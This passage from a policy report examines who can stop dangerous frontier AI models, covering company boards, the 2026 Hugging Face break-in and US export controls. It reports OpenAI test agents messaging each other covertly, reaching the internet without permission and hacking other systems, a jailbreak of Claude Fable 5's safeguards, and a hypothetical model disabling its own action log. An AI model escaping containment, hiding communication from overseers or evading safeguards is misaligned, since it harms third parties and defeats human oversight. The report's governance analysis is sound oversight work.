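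The nonprofit's board also has trouble acting independently of the company. In September 2026 all its directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so if they had used their power to remove the company's directors, they would mostly have been removing themselves. OpenAI had until late October to name a second director who would serve only the nonprofit, but the two directors it added that summer joined both boards. Each of them runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

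Not For Private Gain found no sign that the committee, whose members are part-time, had its own staff. Under the California agreement, the company must supply the people and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board has the final word if they disagree about the amount. If the committee is short of staff, the most likely explanation is that the nonprofit has not insisted on more.

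The nonprofit controls the company through a special class of shares, which its board may choose to give up. The nonprofit must notify California's attorney general 21 days before it agrees to a change of control, and the attorney general could take a dispute over the agreement to court. But the agreement gives neither state the power to halt a model.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Those directors now hold a majority on the board, according to *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026). The board could forbid a release by an ordinary vote, but to stop a model the trustees would have to persuade the directors, or replace them and wait for the new ones to act.

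Yoshino and Lemos call the Trust "genuinely innovative" but complain that it operates in almost complete secrecy. Its governing agreement is not public, its trustees serve only one-year terms, and shareholders can override its decisions in ways few outsiders understand.

Anthropic said when it introduced the Trust in 2023 that the trustees would elect their own successors, so their short terms are a smaller problem than they would be if the company decided who stayed on. The shareholders' override is more serious. Anthropic said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise as the Trust gained power. It described the override as a safeguard for an untested design. Wanting such a safeguard is reasonable, but outsiders don't know how large the majority must be, and a refusal to launch a valuable model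 could unite enough investors to reach it.

Amodei, the chief executive, has cited the Trust as an example of independent accountability, but he concedes that the industry should look for mechanisms that go further.

Most decisions about a particular model never reach the trustees. Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that applied in 2025, the chief executive and a designated safety official decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough, and informed the board and the Trust. Anthropic has since adopted version 3 of the policy, which may have changed the procedure. Unless version 3 gives the directors a vote, they would have to overrule a decision management had already made to stop a model.

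Other companies describe their procedures even less clearly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria borrowed largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It found that the policies often left unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The median score for governance was 20%, but a company that copied its rivals' best practice on each point would have scored 75%. Only Anthropic described a dedicated risk officer in detail. These scores measure written policies, so a company could do better or worse in practice.

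### Companies with a controlling owner

At Google, Meta and xAI, one or two people can choose the whole board. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, where the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold slightly more than half the votes. Mark Zuckerberg holds about three-fifths of the votes at Meta. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, became part of his rocket company, SpaceX, in 2026, and he holds most of the votes at SpaceX. SpaceX is a Texas company, so Delaware court rulings do not bind its directors.

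Directors of these companies can still refuse a launch, and the law expects them to use their own judgement. But a founder with most of the votes could replace them and ask the new directors to approve it. At Meta and xAI the founder also runs the company, so the board would be overruling the person who can remove it. At Alphabet, neither Page nor Brin is the chief executive, and if both wanted a model stopped, they could probably make the company stop it.

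Founder control can also make a stop easier. A founder who decided to delay a model for safety would not have to fear a revolt by other shareholders, a protection OpenAI's directors lacked in 2023. But nobody inside the company can force a delay on a founder who does not want one.

| Company | Who chooses the directors | How a board that said no could lose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The nonprofit's board, whose members mostly sit on both boards | Staff and investors threaten to leave, or the nonprofit gives up its special shares |
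| Anthropic | The Trust, for a majority of seats | A large majority of shareholders changes the Trust |
| Google | Page and Brin, if they vote together | The founders replace the directors |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | He replaces the directors |
| xAI | Musk | He replaces the directors |

A controlling founder can agree to follow someone else's decisions. Yoshino and Lemos belong to Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that rules on whether posts should stay on Meta's platforms. It has issued more than 200 decisions, and Meta must follow its orders to restore or remove posts. The Board has also made over 300 recommendations, which Meta can reject. By the Board's count, Meta has adopted about three-quarters of them, at least in part. The stakes are much lower than with a frontier model, since restoring a post costs Meta almost nothing. Zuckerberg might be less willing to give up the decision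 to launch a product on which Meta had spent billions.

### What happened in the summer of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face is a useful case for judging OpenAI's structure because it did not involve a release. A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell did most of the damage during a routine internal test of its hacking skills. A committee that looked only at releases would have had no reason to examine it.

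The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | The significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the incident |
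| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| 5 July | Evidence that agents had taken over an internal server | Took the server offline and fixed it, then resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Nothing they connected with Hugging Face, while agents broke into its systems | The tests continued |
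| 19–20 July | Another alert, which investigators linked to the break-in | Began stopping the tests and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI took two months to understand the problem. During that time, the June alert gave it two weeks' warning of the main break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the missed signals, and OpenAI agrees that it should have responded sooner to some of them.

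The staff on call that day in June were in much the same position as Northmoor's head of testing. They judged that the matter could wait, which settled what happened next, but they did not know what another team had seen in May. Nor did the leaders who handled the July outage. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier failures. The committee's part-time directors probably had not heard of the message board if the company's own incident managers had not.

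When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July, it said the committee was overseeing the company's review. That role let the committee help hold management to account, but it came too late to give the committee any control over the incident.

OpenAI then paused part of its frontier training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The training was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Separately, OpenAI slowed work on Astra, its next flagship model, in early August because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required the slowdown, and that OpenAI told the White House voluntarily.

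It isn't clear who inside OpenAI ordered any of this. Altman announced the training pause himself, in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). Both he and the company wrote that "we" had paused, and the company's two accounts don't attribute the decision to a board committee. It is also unclear who decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September. The company said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", in the words of CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, but didn't make clear who had made that judgment.

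Most likely, executives made these decisions and informed or consulted the committee. If the committee had forced a pause, OpenAI would have had good reason to say so, because it would have shown the attorneys general that their conditions worked.

Anthropic also halted some of its evaluations in 2026, and Amodei postponed a training run. It is similarly unclear whether the directors chosen by the Trust had any part in either decision.

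### Was the committee passive?

OpenAI's executives can fairly say they did what a good board would have wanted. They stopped valuable work, accepted what the company called "significant cost", and restarted only after adding new safeguards. A committee cannot stop a model that managers have already stopped. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, was satisfied in 2025 that the conditions would put safety first. Even the critics called the final terms a substantial improvement on the original plan in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), though they still thought the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

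Executives also have the advantage of speed over a board. Under a new OpenAI rule, safety, security and research staff immediately receive the most serious alerts from the systems that monitor its models. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. A board could not meet, read the evidence and vote in that time. The rule is close to Victor Stello's approach at Peach Bottom, since doubt now counts in favour of stopping. Under such a rule, the responders on 27 June might well have ended the test.

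Restarting, unlike stopping, can usually wait. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, two days after finding that agents had taken over a server, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. A committee with the right to approve the restart could have asked what the agents had been doing on the server. OpenAI now promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, but it has not said whether the committee will have a role.

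The critics' strongest argument is about the committee's information. Not For Private Gain points out that the Preparedness Framework was 17 months old and did not mention the committee's power to halt a release. It also set out no safeguards for models with critical abilities, though OpenAI had intended to add them before any model reached that level. OpenAI therefore designed Astra's safeguards when the model already existed, then judged for itself that they were good enough. The company says it is updating the policy, but without a standard written in advance, a part-time committee would find it hard to say that the company had fallen short.

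Accounts also differ on who supplies the committee with evidence. According to ETV Bharat, the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team. A spokesperson denied this and said that specialists in hacking, biology and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety. Either way, Caputo's worry from 2024 remains, because the committee depends on people whose careers the chief executive controls.

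A less convincing criticism concerns testimony by Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards. When a lawyer asked him whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, Taylor said that the for-profit company "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit makes grants. Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders have forgotten the nonprofit's duty of oversight. But the question was about staff, and it would be odd if the nonprofit duplicated the laboratory's work.

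The available evidence suggests that the committee has been active on releases, but nobody outside OpenAI can say whether it has done anything about internal tests. If it knew nothing about the Hugging Face incident, it would be unfair to call it passive. But it had been responsible for overseeing the company's safety practices since 2024, and it could have required staff to report every case of a model escaping its test environment. Kolter could settle much of this by publishing what the committee knew and when.

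### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits the companies to four layers of checks, according to a commentary in the National Law Review. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave during training and deployment. An internal team confirms that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds. An outside auditor or evaluator tests the same things independently. At the top, an independent board committee oversees the auditors' reports and ensures that the company deals with the problems.

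The design is familiar from banking and company accounts, where others also check managers' work. It might have helped in the summer, because an internal team assigned to follow up problems could have connected the May sighting with the June alert. The Accord also explicitly lists models getting into technical systems in unintended ways among the dangers to watch for.

The committee's task is to see that problems are fixed, but the Accord gives it no stated power to do so. It doesn't authorize the committee to halt a training run, an internal test or a release. It also doesn't specify what the committee must do if an auditor reports a serious danger, how quickly it must meet, or whether it may publish the report. The company picks and pays the auditor, and the Accord sets no test of the auditor's independence. The Accord leaves each company to decide whether to give its committee all of these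 powers. A board could do so by a simple vote, since Delaware law lets it reserve such decisions.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already goes further, because it can halt a release. The Accord could bring a bigger change at companies whose boards have no such committee. But at Meta or xAI, the founder could vote the members of an "independent" committee off the board. The commentary in the National Law Review praises the Accord for bringing safety questions to directors who oversee management, but that works less well when the manager controls them.

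The companies defend this kind of self-regulation as quicker to adapt than law, and the Cato Institute largely agrees. It calls the Accord "sophisticated" and "robust", and approves of letting laboratories choose their own auditors without government licences. But it worries that a new company that never signed could ignore the standard, and that the government's powers under the Accord have no clear limits.

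The Accord is voluntary and carries no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". The Cato Institute suggests it could acquire legal force through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices and might punish a company that broke a public promise. The FTC could easily show that a company had never set up a committee or hired an auditor, but it would have a much harder case against a company whose committee met every month and read every report but approved every launch.

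## What can governments order a developer to stop today?

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department caused Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models, three days after their release. The department used export law, which exists mainly to keep sensitive technology away from foreign armies and spies. This was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

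Governments have other ways to stop a developer, but most are slower, and few cover a model that the developer uses only in-house.

### From release to shutdown in three days

The two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, are the same system with different safeguards. Fable was for the general public and had strong protections against misuse for hacking, including small AI systems called classifiers that detect and block suspicious requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a limited group of organisations, for finding weaknesses in software before attackers did.

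Researchers at Amazon soon found a way to jailbreak Fable, or get around its safeguards, and make it point out software flaws that it should have refused to look for. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly called the administration on the Thursday, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and rents it computers, so it had little obvious reason to raise a false alarm.

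Officials then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the company refused, according to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5* gives a slightly more favorable account of the company, though it is secondhand and based on unnamed officials. In that version, Amodei asked for more time and information but did not promise to withdraw the model, and the Treasury secretary told him he was making a "bad decision".

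The letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 on Friday afternoon. It required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a licence before giving any foreign national anywhere in the world access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard. Mondaq's *License To Model* says the company had 90 minutes to comply.

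The order's licence requirement covered foreigners inside the US, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not American users. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody.

### What the government knew and whom it asked

Lutnick gave no reason in his letter. That night, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Sacks described the danger far more gravely, as the "operability of a cyber weapon".

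Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7. All eight could write the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. If those results are right, the order did not keep foreigners from obtaining anything in Amazon's report, since they can use Kimi without an American licence. Anthropic ran the tests itself and was defending a valuable product, so they are not independent evidence.

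The government also had a better argument than the one about this particular flaw. Fable's underlying abilities were far greater than those of the older models, and only its safeguards kept the public from using them. A small flaw in those safeguards might lead to a larger one, which would expose much more than a flaw in Haiku's would. But that risk was a reason to find out how serious the flaw was, and it is unclear how far anyone had done so by Friday afternoon.

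Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call". When members asked whether his bureau had analysed the danger itself, he said such assessments were the job of another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to S&P Global (2026), he did not say whether CAISI had examined the jailbreak before the letter went out. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

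The National Security Agency may have looked at Amazon's findings first, according to the unnamed officials. Other departments had no formal part. State, Defense and Energy review export licence applications, but Kessler said a letter like Lutnick's did not need their approval and that no interagency review took place. A company applying to export one product may therefore face more checks than the government faced before withdrawing a product from hundreds of millions of people, by Anthropic's count.

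An official with weak evidence might still have been right to act, because even a small chance of danger can justify a brief stop. If a missed danger would do the public 100 units of harm and a needless weekend without Fable would do 0.5, a chance of about 0.5% is enough to justify the stop. Eighteen days without Fable would do about nine times as much harm as a weekend, which raises the threshold to roughly 4%. By then, the officials could also have tried Amazon's method on older models themselves. The order is therefore easier to defend for its first weekend than for the two weeks that followed.

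Anthropic disputed both the facts and the standard. It said that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, and that recalling a model over one would "essentially halt all new model deployments". But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in statute and based on technical evidence. Amodei had argued much the same in an essay published days before the letter arrived.

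### Is using a model an export?

Commerce acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The law lets the Bureau of Industry and Security privately notify a company, in an "is-informed" letter, that it now needs a licence, without consulting the public first. According to Just Security, the bureau has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

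Lutnick cited a section of the Act on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that could help foreign military intelligence. The regulation allows the bureau to demand a licence if it sees an "unacceptable risk" of such use. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, the regulation concerns users from a defined set of countries, such as Russia and China. Lutnick's order, however, applied to citizens of every foreign country, including Britain and Canada.

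It is also unclear whether using Fable counts as an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable never receives its weights or source code. They send a question over the internet and get an answer, as with other online software, and the bureau has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not already cover it.

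The Commerce Department could answer that access does give away the technology, because a foreign rival can train its own model on Fable's replies, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The department could also argue that some replies, such as instructions for building attack software, are themselves controlled technology. That would support a ban on those replies, but it is a weaker basis for banning the whole model unless the filters that block them don't work.

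Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible, while Harvard Law Review found it "novel and uncertain". They may differ partly because Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the court little to decide, but Commerce could send the same kind of letter again at any time. The Act exempts export control decisions from the usual court review of agency actions, although a company can still argue that officials violated the constitution or plainly exceeded their powers.

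### The price of switching the models back on

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, three days after the order. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed the company to restore access to Mythos for a list of approved organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, counts more than 100 of them. The permission also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, according to the letter quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*.

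The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. In exchange, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. Its own announcement went further. The company promised:

- to give officials early access to its most powerful new models and their safeguards
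- to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks
- to supply staff and computing power for joint research
- to work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

It had also trained a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases. The classifier interrupts more harmless programming work too.

Some of these promises have little to do with exports. Export law gives the government no general right to test a model before its release, let alone to borrow a company's computers. It is hard to say how far Anthropic made the promises under pressure, because it already cooperated with government testers and wanted common rules. But refusing would have been difficult while its best product was offline and it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

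The order also affected OpenAI, which is not known to have received a letter. The day Commerce partly cleared Mythos, OpenAI said it would at first release its new model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. The administration had asked it to do so, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Ten days before the Fable order, the president had set up a voluntary scheme under which developers can show officials a new model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part. Counting only formal orders would therefore understate this power's influence.

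### What export law cannot reach

An export control depends on who is using the model and where, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the use is. Lutnick's letter would have allowed an American criminal to keep using Fable but barred a Canadian engineer at Anthropic from working on the repair. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* adds that these controls rely on physical objects inspectors can trace, such as chips with serial numbers. Chris McGuire, a former official who worked on AI and chips, told ChinaTalk that the Biden administration had generally exempted emerging technologies from the deemed-export rules because of the effect on American business.

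More important for frontier AI, no export takes place when an American company's American staff train or test a model on the company's servers. Anthropic's American staff could therefore have kept using both models internally and building their successors. OpenAI's agents could still have broken into Hugging Face if Commerce had sent the company a similar letter in July.

The administration nevertheless plans to keep relying on this power. In October, President Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority (Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Its leaders warned developers against "delayed notification" of incidents after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. They then gave themselves 120 days to decide how the government should handle AI, and discussed no new laws or rules at their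 first meeting (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

One of those leaders, Emil Michael, is the Pentagon's chief technology officer. He said export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line, and that Anthropic had come under them within two hours of refusing to withdraw its jailbroken model (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

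### Europe's power to recall a model

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission a power designed for this purpose. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that doesn't comply with such a request up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

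The Commission can demand steps to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a danger on a European scale. It may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and it can require access to the model, including its source code. The Act sets no such test for a recall, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission may talk to the company beforehand and make any commitments the company offers legally binding. Anthropic's promises to the US government in June have no comparable legal status.

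The Commission does not appear to have publicly used Article 93 against any developer so far. Only a few months have passed, and an evaluation alone could take weeks, so this is not a sign that the Commission is being passive.

A large developer is less certain to obey than the wording suggests. Suppose that Northmoor sells $5 billion of services a year and would gain $300 million by launching before its rival. The largest fine would be $150 million, half of that gain. Northmoor would also risk losing European customers who don't want to depend on a model the Commission has called unsafe, and that may well matter more than the fine.

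The larger gap concerns models that are not on the market. Stijn Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, argues that the Act generally excludes internal research models and pre-release testing, so it may not cover an incident in a test environment. The research prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face is an obvious example. The Act does require providers of the riskiest models to assess dangers that stem from development. That might let the Commission ask about earlier tests of a model now on sale, but the Commission would struggle to do the same for a prototype that never goes on sale.

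European data protection authorities have been quicker than the Commission to stop AI systems, although the law they used has nothing to do with safety. In March 2023, Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. In August 2024, Ireland's authority intervened in training as well, going to court over the use of Europeans' posts to train Grok, the model developed by Elon Musk's xAI. Musk's social network X agreed to suspend that use. But if a developer has handled personal data lawfully, a data protection authority has no obvious ground for stopping a model that helps hackers.

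### Other federal powers in the US

The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. A president could perhaps use it to take over the computers a developer needs for a training run, though this would be a strange reading of a law meant to get things made. Its known use in frontier AI was to gather information. President Biden's 2023 executive order relied on it to make developers report their largest training runs and their safety tests, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

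Sanctions law might not work better than export law. During a declared emergency, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block many dealings with foreigners, and the Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But the Act protects trade in "informational materials", and Harvard Law Review notes that a model's answers may qualify.

To show that a business practice is unfair, the FTC must prove that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injuries that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that aren't outweighed by the practice's benefits. The FTC has used settlements to stop particular uses of AI. In 2021 it made the photo app company Everalbum delete models trained on its users' pictures, and in 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. Both companies agreed to the terms, and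 both orders came after the harm. The Cato Institute mentions reports that the FTC is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident.

Scott Kupor, another of the task force's leaders, pointed to product liability and corporate law as further ways to hold developers responsible, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Those laws mainly determine who pays after harm occurs, which gives a company a reason to be careful but doesn't give officials the right to stop it.

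### California goes to court

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the summer's cyberattacks, the first such suit by a state. He accuses the company of misleading consumers about how safely it tests its models and of creating a public nuisance, the legal term for interfering with the rights or safety of a whole community. In a statement reported by Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, he said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 known incidents.

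Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop breaking the law, make its testing and development safe, and give up any profits from the risky practices he alleges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A judge who granted this could control what OpenAI does inside its laboratory, which neither Lutnick's letter nor, in most cases, Article 93 can do. The judge would then have to decide what safe testing requires, probably with help from experts whom OpenAI's own experts would contradict.

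The complaint also suggests that even an outsider with legal powers to demand documents may learn little. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, Johnson (2026) reports Bonta's claim that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed reports on the incident and was cooperating, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has found.

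The suit came four months after the attack, and nuisance cases can take many years to resolve. Several California cities and counties sued paint makers over lead paint in 2000 and settled in 2019. A judge can issue a temporary order much sooner if the state asks for one and shows that it is likely to win, but even that would take far longer than Lutnick's two hours.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta is suing both OpenAI's nonprofit and its company, using a public nuisance claim to try to change how OpenAI runs tests. His office already had an agreement with OpenAI, negotiated during the company's 2025 restructuring. If that agreement had let him halt a test, he might not have needed the nuisance claim.

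### State laws that require reports

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must also regularly submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This is unusual because it covers models that nobody outside the company has seen. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

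SB 53 does not give California the power to order a developer to stop. Its definition of catastrophic risk (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage) uses almost the same figures as the trigger in Anthropic's draft bill, but in SB 53 they determine what a company has to plan for and report. An expert panel recommended in November that the state add an emergency shutdown power, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

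New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows a similar approach. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version legislators first passed in 2025 would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated changes that removed this rule. Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits but also seems to rely on reports and penalties instead of orders to stop.

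If all these laws had been in force in the summer of 2026, officials might have learned sooner about the agents' earlier escapes, but they would still have had to persuade OpenAI or a judge to end the tests.

### Britain and China

Britain has no law specifically for frontier models. Its AI Security Institute tests them with the developers' consent and cannot block a release. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can forbid or undo the purchase of a company or its technology, so they could stop a foreign buyer from acquiring a British AI lab. The Online Safety Act 2023 lets the regulator Ofcom ask a court to cut off access to a website or app, mainly over illegal content and risks to children.

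The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives British ministers a much broader power. If an emergency threatens serious damage to people, the environment or national security, they can make temporary regulations that prohibit almost any activity they specify. They can do this only if the need is urgent and existing law may not be enough. The regulations expire after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them within seven days of receiving them. No government is known to have used this power, and it would be a drastic way to deal with one faulty model.

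China regulates public AI services both before and after launch. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023), a service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, or the violation is serious, regulators can order it to suspend the service. The rules are as much about political content as about safety. They don't apply to developers that keep a model from the public in mainland China, so on paper they have the same gap as the European Act. In practice, a Chinese company would probably find it hard to refuse an informal request from the government.

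### Is a vague power better than a slow one?

The Cato Institute objects that a president could use undefined powers to punish a company whose products or opinions the president dislikes, such as one whose model officials consider "too woke". It argues that without published reasons, the company has nothing to challenge in court. It also calls Michael's remarks a possible case of "jawboning", in which officials use the threat of sanctions to get a company to agree to something voluntarily.

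Some facts about the Fable case support this suspicion. In March, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous warfare, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

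There is also evidence on the other side. The warning came from one of Anthropic's investors, the government lifted the controls in under three weeks, and it pressed OpenAI to limit a release in the same month. None of this settles why officials acted. A written standard would at least have let outsiders check whether the government was treating Anthropic like its rivals. If the standard had been the ability to write that one exploit, it should have applied to all nine models or to none.

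Members of both parties in Congress raised related complaints. Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, said the government increasingly makes policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

Michael defends the power on the grounds that it lets the administration "act with urgency" when there is a real problem, and he is right that nothing else in American law is as quick. The FTC and California have to build a case before they can act. The state laws give officials information but no power to act on it.

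The speed comes from letting officials act before a hearing, though, and a specific law can allow that too. The NRC closed Peach Bottom within about a week of a tip, and the FAA grounded the 787 on the day of the second battery failure, both under laws written for reactors or aircraft. Britain's emergency powers are broader than American export controls, yet they come with a time limit and a vote in Parliament. Until Congress passes something similar for AI, a government facing a real emergency would probably be right to use whatever general power it has, but urgency is a much weaker excuse for sending Anthropic an order with no reasons and no end date.

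| Power | Who holds it | What it can stop | Trigger | How long it lasts | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Commerce Department | Foreigners' access to a model, and in practice everyone's | A national security risk, which officials need not explain publicly | Until officials lift it | Courts, on narrow grounds |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Supply of a model in the EU | A breach or serious risk; for a recall, whatever is "necessary and appropriate" | No set limit | EU courts |
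| Defense Production Act | US president | Nothing directly, though it might divert computers | A national defence need | While the order stands | Courts, which usually defer |
| FTC Act | FTC, sometimes through a court | An unfair or deceptive practice | Likely substantial injury, or a misleading claim | Often many years | Federal courts |
| California's lawsuit | A state judge, at the attorney general's request | Unsafe testing and development at OpenAI | Proof of deception or a public nuisance | As long as the judge decides | Appeal courts |
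| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | No one | Nothing; officials receive reports and can seek penalties | None for a stop | Not applicable | Courts, for penalties |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Ministers | Almost any specified activity | An urgent threat of serious damage that existing law may not meet | 30 days, unless ministers make new regulations | Parliament and the courts |
| China's generative AI rules | Cyberspace Administration and other regulators | A service offered to the public in mainland China | A serious violation, or refusal to correct one | No set limit | Higher officials or courts, neither independent of the ruling party |

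## Which new public authorities have been proposed, and what could they stop?

By November 2026, Congress had at least five plans to consider for guarding against dangerous AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis and an advocacy group each published one between June and August, and advisers to California's governor published another in November. All five would have outsiders test the most capable models, but they differ on whether anyone could then stop a model that did badly.

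An imaginary case makes the proposed authorities easier to compare. Northmoor, an AI developer, intends to release a new model on 1 June. On 20 May, outside testers find that the model sometimes switches off the log of its own actions. Northmoor's managers think the fault is minor and want to keep the release date.

### An FAA for AI

Amodei called for an agency like the FAA in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay he published on 10 June. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed. Outsiders would have to test large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

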